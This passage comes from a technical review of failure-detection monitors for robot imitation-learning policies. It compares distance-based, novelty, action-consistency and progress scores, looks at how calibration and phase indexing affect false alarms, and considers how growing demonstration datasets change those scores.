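| Pencil | 1.00 / 0.21 | 1.00 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
| Wrench | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
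| Hammer | 0.33 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Knife | 0.67 / 0.29 | 0.88 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Towel | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.90 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.98 |

The Mahalanobis score detected most failures but also raised an alarm in 65% of the successful ACT rollouts and 52% of the successful flow-matching ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.58 with ACT and 0.69 with flow matching, compared with 0.50 for an alarm that is always on. The k-means score did about as badly, at 0.60 and 0.61. Random network distillation, a learned novelty score on the policy's embeddings, reached 0.75 and 0.80, and the action-consistency score reached 0.95 with both policies.

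The policies succeeded in 55% to 80% of 20 rollouts per task, so a typical TPR is computed from four to nine failures, which makes single cells in this table noisy. The gap between the averages is too large for this noise to matter much.

### Why did so many successes raise an alarm?

Zheng and colleagues attribute false alarms to harmless drift. Embeddings vary naturally from one successful rollout to the next, and a score based on distance from a fixed reference set flags this variation as failure. Their own score uses no reference set and compares the policy only with itself, so drift affects it less.

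This can't be the full explanation. The calibration rollouts were successes of the same policy, so they vary naturally too, and the threshold should already allow for this. If the threshold were the highest score among ten calibration rollouts not used to fit the Gaussian, and the new successes resembled those rollouts, the chance of a true false alarm rate above 50% would be only about one in a thousand ($0.5^{10}$). Drift can produce false alarm rates of 52% and 65% only if conditions changed between calibration and test, or if the threshold was faulty.

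One possible cause is the pooling of frames, since the previous section showed that a percentile of pooled frames doesn't control the share of rollouts with an alarm. When Zheng and colleagues raised the percentile from the 95th to the 99.9th, the balanced accuracy of their action-consistency score rose from 0.51 to 0.95, because brief spikes between subtasks had crossed the lower threshold. They report this only for their own score, so the best percentile for the distance scores is unknown.

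At the 99.9th percentile, however, pooling should cause few false alarms. If a rollout lasts 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, ten rollouts have 9,000 frames, and nine of these lie above the threshold. A false alarm rate of 65% would require those nine frames to come from six or seven different rollouts. Distances change smoothly from frame to frame, so all nine more likely come from one or two. Pooling should also cause more false alarms for a spiky score than for a smooth one, yet the action-consistency score kept a TNR of 0.98 under the same rule.

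A more likely cause is the small number of rollouts and the way the team used them. They fitted the Gaussian to the embeddings of the calibration rollouts and set the threshold from the scores of those rollouts. Unless they left each rollout out of the fit when scoring it, as Agia and colleagues did, the threshold was too low.

The embeddings used to fit the mean and covariance tend to have smaller distances than new ones, and the gap can be large when there are only ten rollouts. Suppose PCA keeps 30 components, and the ten rollouts are worth 100 independent embeddings once near-duplicate frames are discounted. If the embeddings are Gaussian, the 99.9th percentile of $M^2$ among the fitted embeddings is about 51, but a new embedding from the same distribution exceeds 51 about 28% of the time. With 51 as the threshold, a successful rollout with ten distinct moments would usually raise an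 alarm even without drift. The k-means score has a similar problem, because k-means places its 64 centres to fit the calibration frames.

In the table, the Mahalanobis score's TPR and TNR moved in opposite directions between ACT and flow matching. In the hammer task, TPR rose from 0.33 to 1.00 while TNR fell from 0.86 to 0.27. In the wrench task, TPR fell from 0.83 to 0.50 while TNR rose from 0.07 to 0.71. This hints at a shift in the threshold, which would produce the same pattern even if the score stayed about equally good.

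Distance scores don't raise constant false alarms wherever they are used. With 50 rollouts, each scored against the other 49, Agia and colleagues got a true negative rate of 0.95 to 0.98 on familiar boxes. When Seligmann and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to the full training data and calibrated on separate rollouts, their threshold was sometimes so high that the monitor missed nearly every failure. Neither experiment is a clean comparison, since the first was a simulation with scripted demonstrations and the second used much larger policies.

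Reusing ten rollouts for both purposes probably caused most of the false alarms, and drift probably caused the rest. Zheng and colleagues could check this without running the robot again by recomputing the thresholds, leaving out each calibration rollout in turn. If the TNR stayed near 0.35, drift would be the better explanation.

### Unfamiliar states that the policy handles

The boxes of a new size were unusual but harmless. Measuring how common such cases are requires two sets of labels, one for anything unusual and one for failures only. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) provide both in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. They recorded an operator steering a robot arm through ten household and workshop tasks, with harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. They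 also recorded an ACT policy soldering by itself, with harmless oddities such as stray screws on the work surface and failures such as a dropped soldering iron.

Their score is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that divides each feature by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between features. They compute it separately for each patch of the image, with a general-purpose image network instead of the policy's encoder. It detected frames containing anything unusual with an ROC-AUC of 0.87 on soldering and 0.71 on the ten other tasks. When they relabelled the harmless oddities as normal, the true negative rate on soldering fell by 23%. The alarms had not changed, so the drop came entirely from alarms on these oddities.

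Rolland and colleagues reduced the problem with a second check. When the distance triggers an alarm, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) compares the current image with one from a demonstration and judges whether the difference endangers the task. The full system had a TPR of 0.86 and a TNR of 0.75. The check also dismissed a few real failures, and it is slow, so frequent false alarms would delay the robot.

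Römer and colleagues prefer the policy's own embeddings, which may be justified for background changes, since a policy might learn to ignore a passer-by. In the box experiment, however, the policy's encoder gave the earliest false alarms of the three networks. A good policy has to represent the size of the box to choose its actions, so a change in size moves the embedding even if the policy can handle the new size.

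How much a false alarm matters depends on what the robot does next. A monitor that stops half of all successful runs is useless if an operator has to come and look each time. Zheng and colleagues instead had the robot return to an earlier safe state and try again. When a learned novelty detector from Xu and colleagues triggered the retries, task success rose from 67% without a monitor to 74%, even though the detector's TNR was only 0.66 with ACT. With Zheng and colleagues' own score, success reached 80%. When an operator deliberately disturbed every run, success was 18% without a monitor, 68% with the novelty detector and 77% with Zheng and colleagues' score.

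### Familiar-looking states in which the policy fails

Missed failures are harder to study because the embedding may have stayed close to normal, or it may have moved away without reaching the threshold. In the hammer task with ACT, the Mahalanobis score missed two-thirds of the failures, but its threshold was fairly high, as the TNR of 0.86 shows.

The knife task with flow matching is a clearer case. The k-means score raised an alarm in 13% of the failures and 67% of the successes, so the failures looked more normal than the successes. This may be because the robot got stuck early, in states that every rollout passes through, and never reached the later stages, where successful rollouts vary more.

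Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on six real tasks, ran 20 rollouts of each, half of them failures, and marked by hand when each failure began. They compared their own monitor, which estimates how much of the task remains and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule, with logpZO, the learned density model of Xu and colleagues, on the same activations. They did not test a Mahalanobis or k-NN score. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, for telling individual moments before a failure began from those after.

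| Task | logpZO (novelty) | Progress estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Move an open candy bag | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Pick up one of two stacked utensils | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Pour coffee beans into a bowl | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Move an open coffee bag | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Stack one block on another | 0.47 | 0.87 |

Block stacking is the best example of failures that resemble normal behaviour. The novelty score detected them no better than chance, while the progress estimate did well on the same activations. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the failures, but the failures did not lie far from normal behaviour. A robot that repeatedly fumbles with a block may pass through states that all look like ordinary grasping, so that only the elapsed time indicates a failure.

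The coffee beans are a more puzzling case. The novelty score reached 0.74, so the activations did change. This counts against the suspicion of Bhardwaj and colleagues that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much, which would make spills a second example of familiar-looking failure. A simpler explanation is that a robot can spill beans and still pour on schedule, which a progress estimate can't detect. That explanation is also uncertain, because a version of the probe trained without this task scored 0.84 on it, and with only ten failures it is hard to tell which figure to believe.

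Scores computed from one moment at a time cannot detect some failures. Rolland and colleagues mention a task in which the robot must press buttons in a given order. If it presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each state matches one in the demonstrations, so no choice of distance or threshold would detect the failure.

### Which tasks suit a distance score?

The Mahalanobis score performed best on the cup task for both policies that Zheng and colleagues tested, with balanced accuracies of 0.84 and 0.81. The task involves rigid objects and a short sequence of movements, and the policies succeeded on it most often. When successful rollouts resemble one another, the reference cloud is compact, so a failure can stand out at a smaller distance from it.

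The towel task is the opposite case, because cloth folds differently every time. With ACT, the Mahalanobis score raised an alarm in every towel rollout, whether or not it succeeded. The towel was also the only task on which action consistency did poorly, catching half of the failures. Zheng and colleagues explain that the policy's plans change more from step to step when it handles cloth, even in successful rollouts. With flow matching, the gap between the methods nearly closed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for both distance scores and 0.75 for action consistency. Cloth was hard for every monitor in the study, so poor results on it are weak evidence against distance scores in particular.

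How well distance detects a failure depends as much on the kind of failure as on the task. Distance works best when the failure leaves the scene in a state that successful runs never visit, as with the wrongly turned T-shaped block. A brief slip produces only a few unusual embeddings, and a stalled robot may produce none.

The unusual part also has to be large enough to change the embedding. Zheng and colleagues averaged the encoder's outputs into one vector, which dilutes any change confined to a small part of the input. Rolland and colleagues scored each image patch separately, with its own threshold. They found this helped most on the soldering task, where the anomalies are confined to a small area, and less on the ten more varied tasks.

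## What changes when the reference set is indexed by phase or timestep?

A pooled reference set combines embeddings from every moment of the task, so a low score means only that the current embedding resembles some normal moment. An indexed reference set keeps a separate part for each phase or timestep, and the monitor compares the embedding only with the part for the current point in the task. This can detect a robot that is in a normal state at the wrong time. But the monitor then has to determine how far along the task should be, which is most of the difficulty.

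### A robot stuck in a familiar state

Suppose a normal attempt by the cup robot takes 40 queries. The robot reaches for the cup during queries 1 to 16, grasps it during queries 17 to 24 and carries it to the box during queries 25 to 40. Let the embedding be a single number that averages 0 during reaching, 5 during grasping and 10 during carrying, with a standard deviation of 1 within each phase. A Gaussian fitted to the pooled reference set has mean 5 and standard deviation 4.58.

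In one rollout the gripper closes just beside the cup. The next images show the cup still standing on the table, so the policy moves the arm back above the cup, where the arm hovers.

| Query | What the robot does | Embedding | Pooled Mahalanobis score | Expected phase | Score against that phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reaches for the cup | 0.4 | 1.00 | Reaching | 0.4 |
| 20 | Closes the gripper | 5.3 | 0.07 | Grasping | 0.3 |
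| 30 | Carries the cup (success) | 9.8 | 1.05 | Carrying | 0.2 |
| 30 | Hovers with an empty gripper (failure) | 0.6 | 0.96 | Carrying | 9.4 |

The hovering robot's pooled score is slightly lower than that of the robot carrying the cup, so any threshold that flags the first also flags the second. A pooled k-NN score fails too, because the reference set contains hundreds of reaching embeddings close to 0.6. Measured against the carrying phase alone, the hovering robot's embedding is 9.4 standard deviations from the mean.

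Write $b(t)$ for the part of the reference set that the monitor expects to match at time $t$. The indexed score is

$$s_t = d(e_t, R_{b(t)}).$$

Restricting the reference set to one phase or timestep never lowers a k-NN distance, because removing reference embeddings cannot bring the nearest ones closer. Scores of normal moments rise as well, so the monitor needs a new threshold.

Pooled scores detect some stuck robots. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) describes a rice-scooping robot whose Mahalanobis distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon moved outside the target bowl. The robot then stayed stuck for the rest of the trial. The paper also reports that the distance barely changes while the camera image stays the same. A robot stuck with its spoon outside the bowl therefore keeps a high score, while one stuck above a cup that every demonstration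 approaches keeps a low score.

### Where the index comes from

There are three common ways to choose $b(t)$:

- **Elapsed time.** The monitor compares query 30 with query 30 of the reference rollouts, or with a bin of neighbouring queries. This needs no labels.
- **Labelled phase.** A person or a program divides the demonstrations into phases such as reaching and grasping. At run time, a rule or a learned estimate determines the current phase.
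- **Matching.** The monitor looks for the demonstration moment most similar to the current one. A forward-only version lets the match stay where it is or advance, but not go back.

(The separate Gaussians that Seligmann and colleagues fit to each position in the action chunk are also an index, but there the position is always known. An index by task likewise takes its value from the instruction.)

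These choices treat the hovering robot very differently. At query 30 its embedding is 0.6.

| Index | Part of the reference set used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Carrying | 9.4 |
| Phase that advances only after the previous one is complete | Grasping | 4.4 |
| Forward-only matching | Grasping | 4.4 |
| Most similar moment, in any order | Reaching | 0.6 |

Matching without an order constraint gives the same result as pooling the reference set. So does predicting the phase with a classifier that uses only the current embedding, because it will label the hovering robot as reaching. Detecting this failure requires an index that includes information missing from the current embedding, such as the time or what the robot has already done.

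Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, call the underlying problem perceptual aliasing. The current sensor readings may not be enough to make a decision, because the decision can depend on which goals the robot has already reached. Their system stores the task as a sequence of skills, each with a target region for the robot's hand, and moves to the next skill only when the hand enters the current skill's region.

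The idea of matching frames regardless of their order often comes from work on recovery, where it makes sense. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the most similar frame from successful demonstrations of the same task and uses it to steer a robot back on course. After a missed grasp, a frame of reaching for the cup is the right one to retrieve. But a monitor that used the same frame as its reference would score the robot's state as normal.

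Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, needed forward-only matching for a policy that follows a demonstration step by step, and their method could supply a monitor with its phase estimate. Let $c_t(s)$ measure how badly the current camera images match demonstration step $s$, using features from a general-purpose image network. The tracker computes

$$F_t(s) = c_t(s) + \min_{0 \le \delta \le K}\big[F_{t-1}(s-\delta) + \lambda(\delta)\big],$$

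the lowest total mismatch of any path that ends at step $s$ and advances by at most $K$ steps at a time. The penalty $\lambda(\delta)$ discourages stalling and skipping. The step with the lowest $F_t$ is the estimate of progress. The tracker includes the wrist cameras because they show how the gripper sits relative to the object, which the head camera often misses.

A separate rule moves the phase estimate back when an earlier phase fits the current images clearly better, so that the robot repeats the failed step. A monitor that used this tracker would have to treat each backward jump as a warning, because the index reset would otherwise hide the missed grasp.

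Forward-only matching can also miss a stalled robot. If the robot hovers above the cup and never closes the gripper, the match stays at the end of the reaching phase and the distance remains low. The lag between the matched moment and the clock is then the useful signal. Xu, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations*, use this lag to decide when a robot is stuck and should start exploring. Their controller finds the nearest demonstration state and compares its time index with a reference clock. If the lag exceeds a threshold, the controller stops the clock and counts how long the robot has been stuck. They tested this only in a two-dimensional maze, with robot states instead of embeddings.

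The progress monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues raises an alarm based only on how far a rollout lags behind the progress expected from the average duration of successful demonstrations. In 600 simulated rollouts on six tasks, its ROC-AUC for whole rollouts was 0.91, about the same as the 0.90 of the learned novelty score logpZO. For single moments, its ROC-AUC was 0.79, against 0.89 for logpZO. Lag also takes time to build up. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor had caught none of the failures after a quarter of the episode, 19% after half and 64% by the end.

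### A time-varying threshold is a different change

Functional conformal bands, described earlier, also use the time since the start of the rollout. They change the threshold but not the pooled score, so they can't recover information that the score has lost. In the cup example, the threshold at query 30 has to allow the successful carrying score of 1.05, so the hovering robot passes with a score of 0.96.

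A band can still catch some stuck robots. Normal grasping embeddings lie near the pooled mean and almost always score below 0.7, so the band could be set at 0.7 around query 20. A robot still reaching at that point scores about 1.0 and sets off the alarm. This works only because reaching embeddings lie further from the pooled mean than grasping embeddings do. The band will miss a robot that stalls in a phase with lower scores than the phase it should be in.

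Engineers can also combine an indexed reference set with a separate threshold for each phase. This helps when the score varies more in one phase than in another. That may happen especially with a k-NN distance, which does not divide by the spread of the reference data.

### What indexing costs

**Fewer samples.** Fifty demonstrations of 40 queries give 2,000 embeddings in a pooled set but only 50 for each timestep. Suppose PCA has reduced the embeddings to 30 numbers and they follow a Gaussian. With unlimited reference data, the average $M^2$ of a new normal embedding is 30. With a mean and covariance estimated from $n$ independent embeddings of $d$ numbers, it is

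$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2},$$

which is 85 for $n = 50$ and $d = 30$. Scores also vary more from one normal embedding to the next, so the threshold has to rise and mild failures slip under it. Without the PCA step, a 512-dimensional embedding would leave most directions in each bin with no variance at all.

Wider bins provide more samples for estimating each covariance matrix, although neighbouring frames add less information than the same number of independent frames would. Another option is to keep a separate mean for each timestep and estimate one covariance matrix from all the deviations, as Lee and colleagues did for image classes. The score then can't be strict in precise phases and lenient in loose ones. Ignoring correlations between dimensions, as Rolland and colleagues do, takes far fewer samples.

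One advantage of single-timestep bins for a k-NN score is that each demonstration contributes only one embedding to a bin, so several of the nearest neighbours can't come from the same odd moment in one demonstration.

**Variable speed.** Say a cautious but successful rollout takes 50 queries instead of 40. At query 30 the robot is where the demonstrations were at query 24, still grasping, while the time index expects it to be carrying. The score is about 5 and the alarm is false. The obvious repair is to accept any moment within $w$ queries of the clock:

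$$s_t = \min_{|j-t| \le w} d(e_t, R_j).$$

With $w = 0$ this is strict time indexing, and with $w$ as long as the task it searches the whole reference set. A window of 6 is just wide enough for the slow rollout. The last stored reaching moment is at query 16, so if the hovering robot returns to its position above the cup at query 22, a window of 6 raises the alarm at query 23 and a window of 10 raises it at query 27. The window that tolerates slow successes therefore also sets the minimum lag at which a stall can be detected.

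A robot that misses the cup, goes back and grasps it on the second attempt has succeeded, but a monitor with a forward-only index raises an alarm as soon as the arm goes back. With a time index, the rest of the rollout is compared with the wrong bins. This problem matters most for systems designed to retry. Zheng and colleagues report that their robot returned to an earlier state an average of 1.26 times per successful episode across their six real tasks. Adding a time-indexed distance score to such a system would require resetting the clock at every return. If the policy retries on its own, the monitor has no signal for when to reset it.

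**Errors in the phase estimate.** In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a linear readout of π0.5's activations predicted progress with an $R^2$ of 0.95. If progress values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error is about 6% of the task, or between two and three queries out of 40. In their later work on the progress monitor, the $R^2$ on successful policy rollouts was 0.83, which under the same assumption corresponds to an error of nearly five queries. Errors of that size hardly matter in the middle of a long phase, but they can put a brief grasp entirely in the wrong bin.

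The estimate may also be wrong in ways these averages don't show. When the team kept the images but changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the readout hardly changed, so it would show normal progress for a robot moving the wrong object. Retraining the readout on altered instructions fixed this but reduced the $R^2$ to 0.33.

### What experiments have found

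No published study appears to compare pooled and indexed versions of the same distance on the same policy embeddings. The closest test is by Willibald and Lee, whose monitor uses forces and velocities. Their robot had to pick up a plastic crate by pressing the slides of a spring-loaded gripper down the side of the crate, locking them and rotating the gripper into place. An algorithm divided three demonstrations into five skills without labels. For each skill, they fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the demonstrations and three successful robot runs.

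At run time the monitor takes the position and orientation $p$ of the robot's hand and computes the velocity and force that the current skill's model predicts there, with their covariance. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of the measured values $\xi$ from that prediction:

$$M(\xi) = \sqrt{\big(\xi-\mu(p)\big)^\top \Sigma(p)^{-1}\big(\xi-\mu(p)\big)}.$$

Where the demonstrations varied a lot, $\Sigma(p)$ is large and the monitor allows larger deviations. For example, the monitor was less sensitive to vertical force while the robot was pushing the gripper down and tensioning the springs attached to its slides, because that force had varied more between runs then than at the start of the skill. The threshold for each skill is the largest distance in its training data, and the alarm goes off after the distance has been above it for 300 milliseconds. If the hand is somewhere the training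 data do not cover, the monitor doesn't check the forces and hands the robot over to a supervisor, which is a sensible way to deal with nearly empty bins.

Willibald and Lee compared this monitor with one that fits a single mixture to the whole task. The table gives the share of runs that each version judged correctly.

| Type of run | One model per skill | One model for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
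| Someone pushes against the gripper | 100% | 100% |
| Slides lock too early | 100% | 0% |
| Someone pulls the gripper away | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper misses the crate | 100% | 0% |
| Successful run | 100% | 0% |

The locked slides resemble the stuck robot, because the gripper can no longer move as the skill requires. The whole-task model missed this failure every time and raised a false alarm in every successful run. Yet it raised no alarm in two kinds of failed run, possibly because its false alarms came during the last two skills, which a run that fails in the third skill never reaches.

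The gap is large, but Willibald and Lee had only ten runs of each anomaly and set aside 30% of the data for validation, or about three runs per anomaly. The comparison also changes two things at once, because dividing the task into skills gives each skill its own threshold as well as its own Gaussians. They attribute the whole-task model's failure partly to its single threshold and partly to mixture components spread unevenly over the skills, so a better-fitted pooled mixture might have failed less badly. Both versions already condition on the position of the hand, which is itself a kind of index.

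In earlier work they had indexed by time, but they gave this up because contact forces depend on how the robot touches its surroundings, and an index by time or progress would require every run to have the same force profile. Their argument is strongest for contact tasks. An index by position alone would miss a robot hovering above a cup, because its position and forces are both normal.

The detector of Rolland and colleagues, which doesn't use the policy's embeddings, stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature for every timestep of the demonstrations. It behaves more like a pooled detector than an indexed one because it compares the current image with all the timesteps and keeps the lowest distance. It then applies the matched timestep's threshold. Rolland and colleagues chose this so that the robot could work at a different speed from the operator, and they acknowledge that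 it makes the detector less sensitive to ordering errors. A robot stuck above the cup would match an early timestep and also get that timestep's threshold.

Their matching corrects for the robot's speed but not for differences between demonstrations. The mean for timestep 20 averages the twentieth frame of every demonstration, and if one operator was still reaching while another had begun to grasp, the average describes neither. The detector's ROC-AUC was higher than logpZO's by 0.05 on the ten varied tasks and by 0.04 on soldering. This comparison doesn't show that the stored timesteps caused the lead, because the two scores differ in many other ways.

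*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) conditions its novelty scores on progress. During training, a vision-language model labels which of two short clips is further along. A network turns these labels into a number that rises from 0 to 1 over each demonstration, however long it lasts, and an extra output on the policy learns to predict that number. Separate detectors score pairs of objects, such as gripper and cup, and the monitor gives little weight to pairs that don't matter at that stage. Balanced accuracy on three real tasks was 73.4%, against 65.2% for the best competing method. The detectors also differ from the competing methods in using 3D points of selected objects, so how much the progress index contributed to the gain is unknown.

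The recovery system of Zheng and colleagues indexes embeddings from the policy's own encoder by task checkpoint. A vision-language model watches the demonstration videos and picks out moments such as the completion of a grasp, and the system stores one embedding for each. At run time it tracks the cosine similarity to every checkpoint and considers one passed when its similarity has stopped rising for 30 steps. The system uses these checkpoints to choose where the robot should return to, but its alarm comes from an action-consistency score. Nobody has reported how well distance to the expected checkpoint would work as an alarm.

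The choice of stored embedding matters for any reference set indexed by phase. At each checkpoint, the method keeps the embedding from the most typical demonstration, meaning the one in the densest part of the group, rather than averaging them all. On a simulated task of closing a fridge, where the demonstrations shut the doors in different orders, storing the mean instead reduced task success from 70% to 62%. The 70% comes from 50 rollouts. If the 62% does too, the difference is 35 successes against 31, which could easily be chance.

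Splitting the data by phase doesn't guarantee one cluster per phase. If the demonstrations at a checkpoint form two groups, for example because the task can be done in two orders, a single Gaussian gives low anomaly scores to embeddings in the empty space between them, just as a pooled Gaussian does between phases. Comparing rollouts with a single typical embedding avoids that mistake but would make every rollout that uses the other order look anomalous. For an alarm, a k-NN score within each phase seems better, provided that each way of doing the task appears in more than $k$ demonstrations.

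## What happens to the scores as the demonstration dataset grows?

Teams keep collecting demonstrations after the first policy works, and the reference set usually grows with the training set. This changes a distance score in three ways. More samples of the same behaviour give better estimates of its mean, spread and density. More varied demonstrations widen the range of states that count as normal. And if the team retrains the policy on the larger dataset, the encoder changes, and so does every stored embedding. Published results usually mix these effects, although they need different responses.

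### Better estimates of the same behaviour

The previous section gave the average $M^2$ of a new normal embedding when a program estimates the mean and covariance from $n$ independent Gaussian samples of $d$ numbers. If the program divides by $n-1$ in the covariance, as many statistics packages do, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M^2_{\text{new}}\big] = d\cdot\frac{n+1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n-d-2},$$

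while the embeddings used in the fit average only $d(n-1)/n$. The factor $(n+1)/n$ comes from the error in the mean and is almost always negligible. The last factor comes from inverting an estimated matrix. If an estimated variance is wrong by half in either direction, 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, its inverse is 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. Errors in the covariance therefore inflate distances on balance, and the inflation is severe when $n$ is not much larger than $d$.

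The table shows the effect for $d = 100$. The last column is for a failure that moves the embedding by 10 standard deviations in one direction, and gives the resulting increase in $M^2$ divided by the normal variation of $M^2$.

| Independent samples | Average $M^2$, fitted | Average $M^2$, new | Standard deviation, new | Failure signal ÷ normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5 | 204 | 41 | 4.9 |
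| 500 | 99.8 | 126 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 111 | 17 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 101 | 14 | 7.0 |

More data makes the score better at separating failures from normal behaviour, but most of the gain comes while the dataset is still small. At $n = 200$, no point used in the fit can score above $(n-1)^2/n \approx 198$, which is below the average score of a new point, so leave-trajectory-out calibration is essential.

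The alarm threshold has to be recalculated after each refit. At $n = 200$, 95% of new normal embeddings score below about 278, so the failure in the table, which scores about 407, sets off the alarm. After refitting on 10,000 samples, the same failure scores about 202. A threshold of 278 would now miss it, even though the new fit separates it better from normal embeddings. The 95% threshold for the new fit is about 126.

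### Frames are not independent samples

In practice $n$ is much smaller than the number of frames. For example, in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations of a small robot arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. The smallest set alone contains 6,139 frames, about 500 per demonstration, because the cameras recorded 30 frames per second.

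Most of those frames add little information. Cowling scored many of the policies twice on recorded demonstrations, once on every frame and once on every fifth, and the average error of the predicted actions changed by only 0.2 to 0.3%. If the frames had been independent, and the standard deviation of their errors had been about equal to the mean, dropping four-fifths of the 13,372 held-out frames would typically have changed the average by about 1%. The skipped frames must have closely resembled the frames next to them.

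Some things also stay constant through a whole demonstration, such as where the ball starts or how the operator likes to approach it. Suppose there are 50 demonstrations of 500 frames each, the embedding has 100 dimensions, and half of the variance in every direction lies between demonstrations. Even if the frames were otherwise independent, embeddings from a new demonstration would average an $M^2$ of roughly 140 instead of 100. A reference set of 350 independent samples would give the same average, although this one holds 25,000 frames. Doubling the camera's frame rate would hardly change the average, but it would fall to about 125 with 100 demonstrations and about 105 with 500.

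The effective sample is even smaller for conditions that change less often. Cowling's demonstrations came in nine batches under slightly different lighting, so along an embedding direction that encodes lighting, the Gaussian is fitted to nine distinct values, however many frames there are. The number of demonstrations or recording sessions is a safer guide to how well a Gaussian is estimated than the number of frames.

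### Neighbours move closer together

A k-NN score has no covariance matrix to estimate, but its distances depend on the size of the reference set. The density formula from the earlier section gives

$$r_k \propto \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/q},$$

where $N$ is the number of reference embeddings and $q$ is the effective dimension, meaning the number of directions in which normal embeddings vary around a typical point. This is usually far below the length of the embedding. With $k$ fixed, ten times more data multiplies the distance by $10^{-1/q}$.

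| Effective dimension $q$ | Distance after 10 times more data | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 of the old value | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1,024 times |
| 50 | 0.95 | about $10^{15}$ times |

Cowling's data allow a rough check in two dimensions. Cowling used camera images to find where the balls lay in each episode, then measured the distance to the nearest placement in the training set. The dataset grew by a factor of 16.7, from 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the formula predicts that distances shrink by a factor of 0.24, from 25 mm to about 6 mm. The median actually fell to 5 mm. The link between this distance and success was also weaker in larger datasets, which makes sense if almost every placement ends up with a close neighbour.

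Embeddings have more effective dimensions than positions on a table, so their distances shrink more slowly as the dataset grows, but an old threshold can still become too high. If the effective dimension $q$ is 10 and the threshold was 1.0 before the dataset grew tenfold, the equivalent threshold is now 0.79, and the old one would miss a failure at a distance of 0.9. The distances of failures well outside the normal region hardly shrink, so with an updated threshold these failures stand out more than before.

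Raising $k$ in proportion to $N$, as Sun and colleagues did with photographs, keeps distances for normal inputs roughly constant and protects against a problem that more data can cause.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) illustrates that problem with two classes of points, each following a Gaussian. As the sample grows, the most extreme points of one class get closer to the other class, until the gap between them nearly vanishes. The same can happen in a monitor. Suppose normal embeddings along some direction have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a failure lands at 4.5. The largest of 1,000 normal values is typically about 3.2, so the failure lies 1.3 from its nearest neighbour ($k = 1$). With 100,000 values, the largest is about 4.4 and the distance falls to 0.1. If $k$ grows in proportion to the data, from 5 to 500, the distance to the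 $k$-th neighbour stays at about 1.9.

### Wider coverage

Real datasets rarely grow by repeating the same behaviour. New demonstrations bring new objects, positions and operators, and this changes what counts as normal.

In the earlier cup example, the tilt averages 0 in the first batch of demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second batch, the box is narrower, so operators tilt the cup to fit it in, and the tilt averages 2 with the same standard deviation. Each batch contributes 1,000 independent embeddings. The table compares the scores when the reference set holds only the first batch and when it holds both.

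| State | Mahalanobis, first batch | Mahalanobis, both | 5th neighbour, first batch | 5th neighbour, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cup (tilt 0) | 0 | 0.9 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Cup tilted into a narrow box (tilt 2) | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | under 0.01 |
| Falling cup (tilt 4) | 8.0 | 2.7 | 2.70 | 0.70 |

Both scores are now low for the deliberate tilt, so it no longer triggers a false alarm. The falling cup has become harder to detect, especially with the Gaussian, which has to cover both batches and the gap between them. The cup's contribution to $M^2$ drops from 64 to about 7. In an embedding with 99 other directions, $M^2$ varies by about 14 between normal moments, so the contribution no longer stands out. The k-NN score does better in this single direction because it measures distance from the nearest batch, although variation in the other directions can hide its signal too.

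As the dataset's coverage widens, a monitor could give low scores in regions where demonstrations are plentiful but the policy still fails. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a comparison of imitation-learning methods, found that for many combinations of policy and simulated task, success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and in some cases it fell. The paper suggests that the greater variability of larger datasets does not necessarily help learning.

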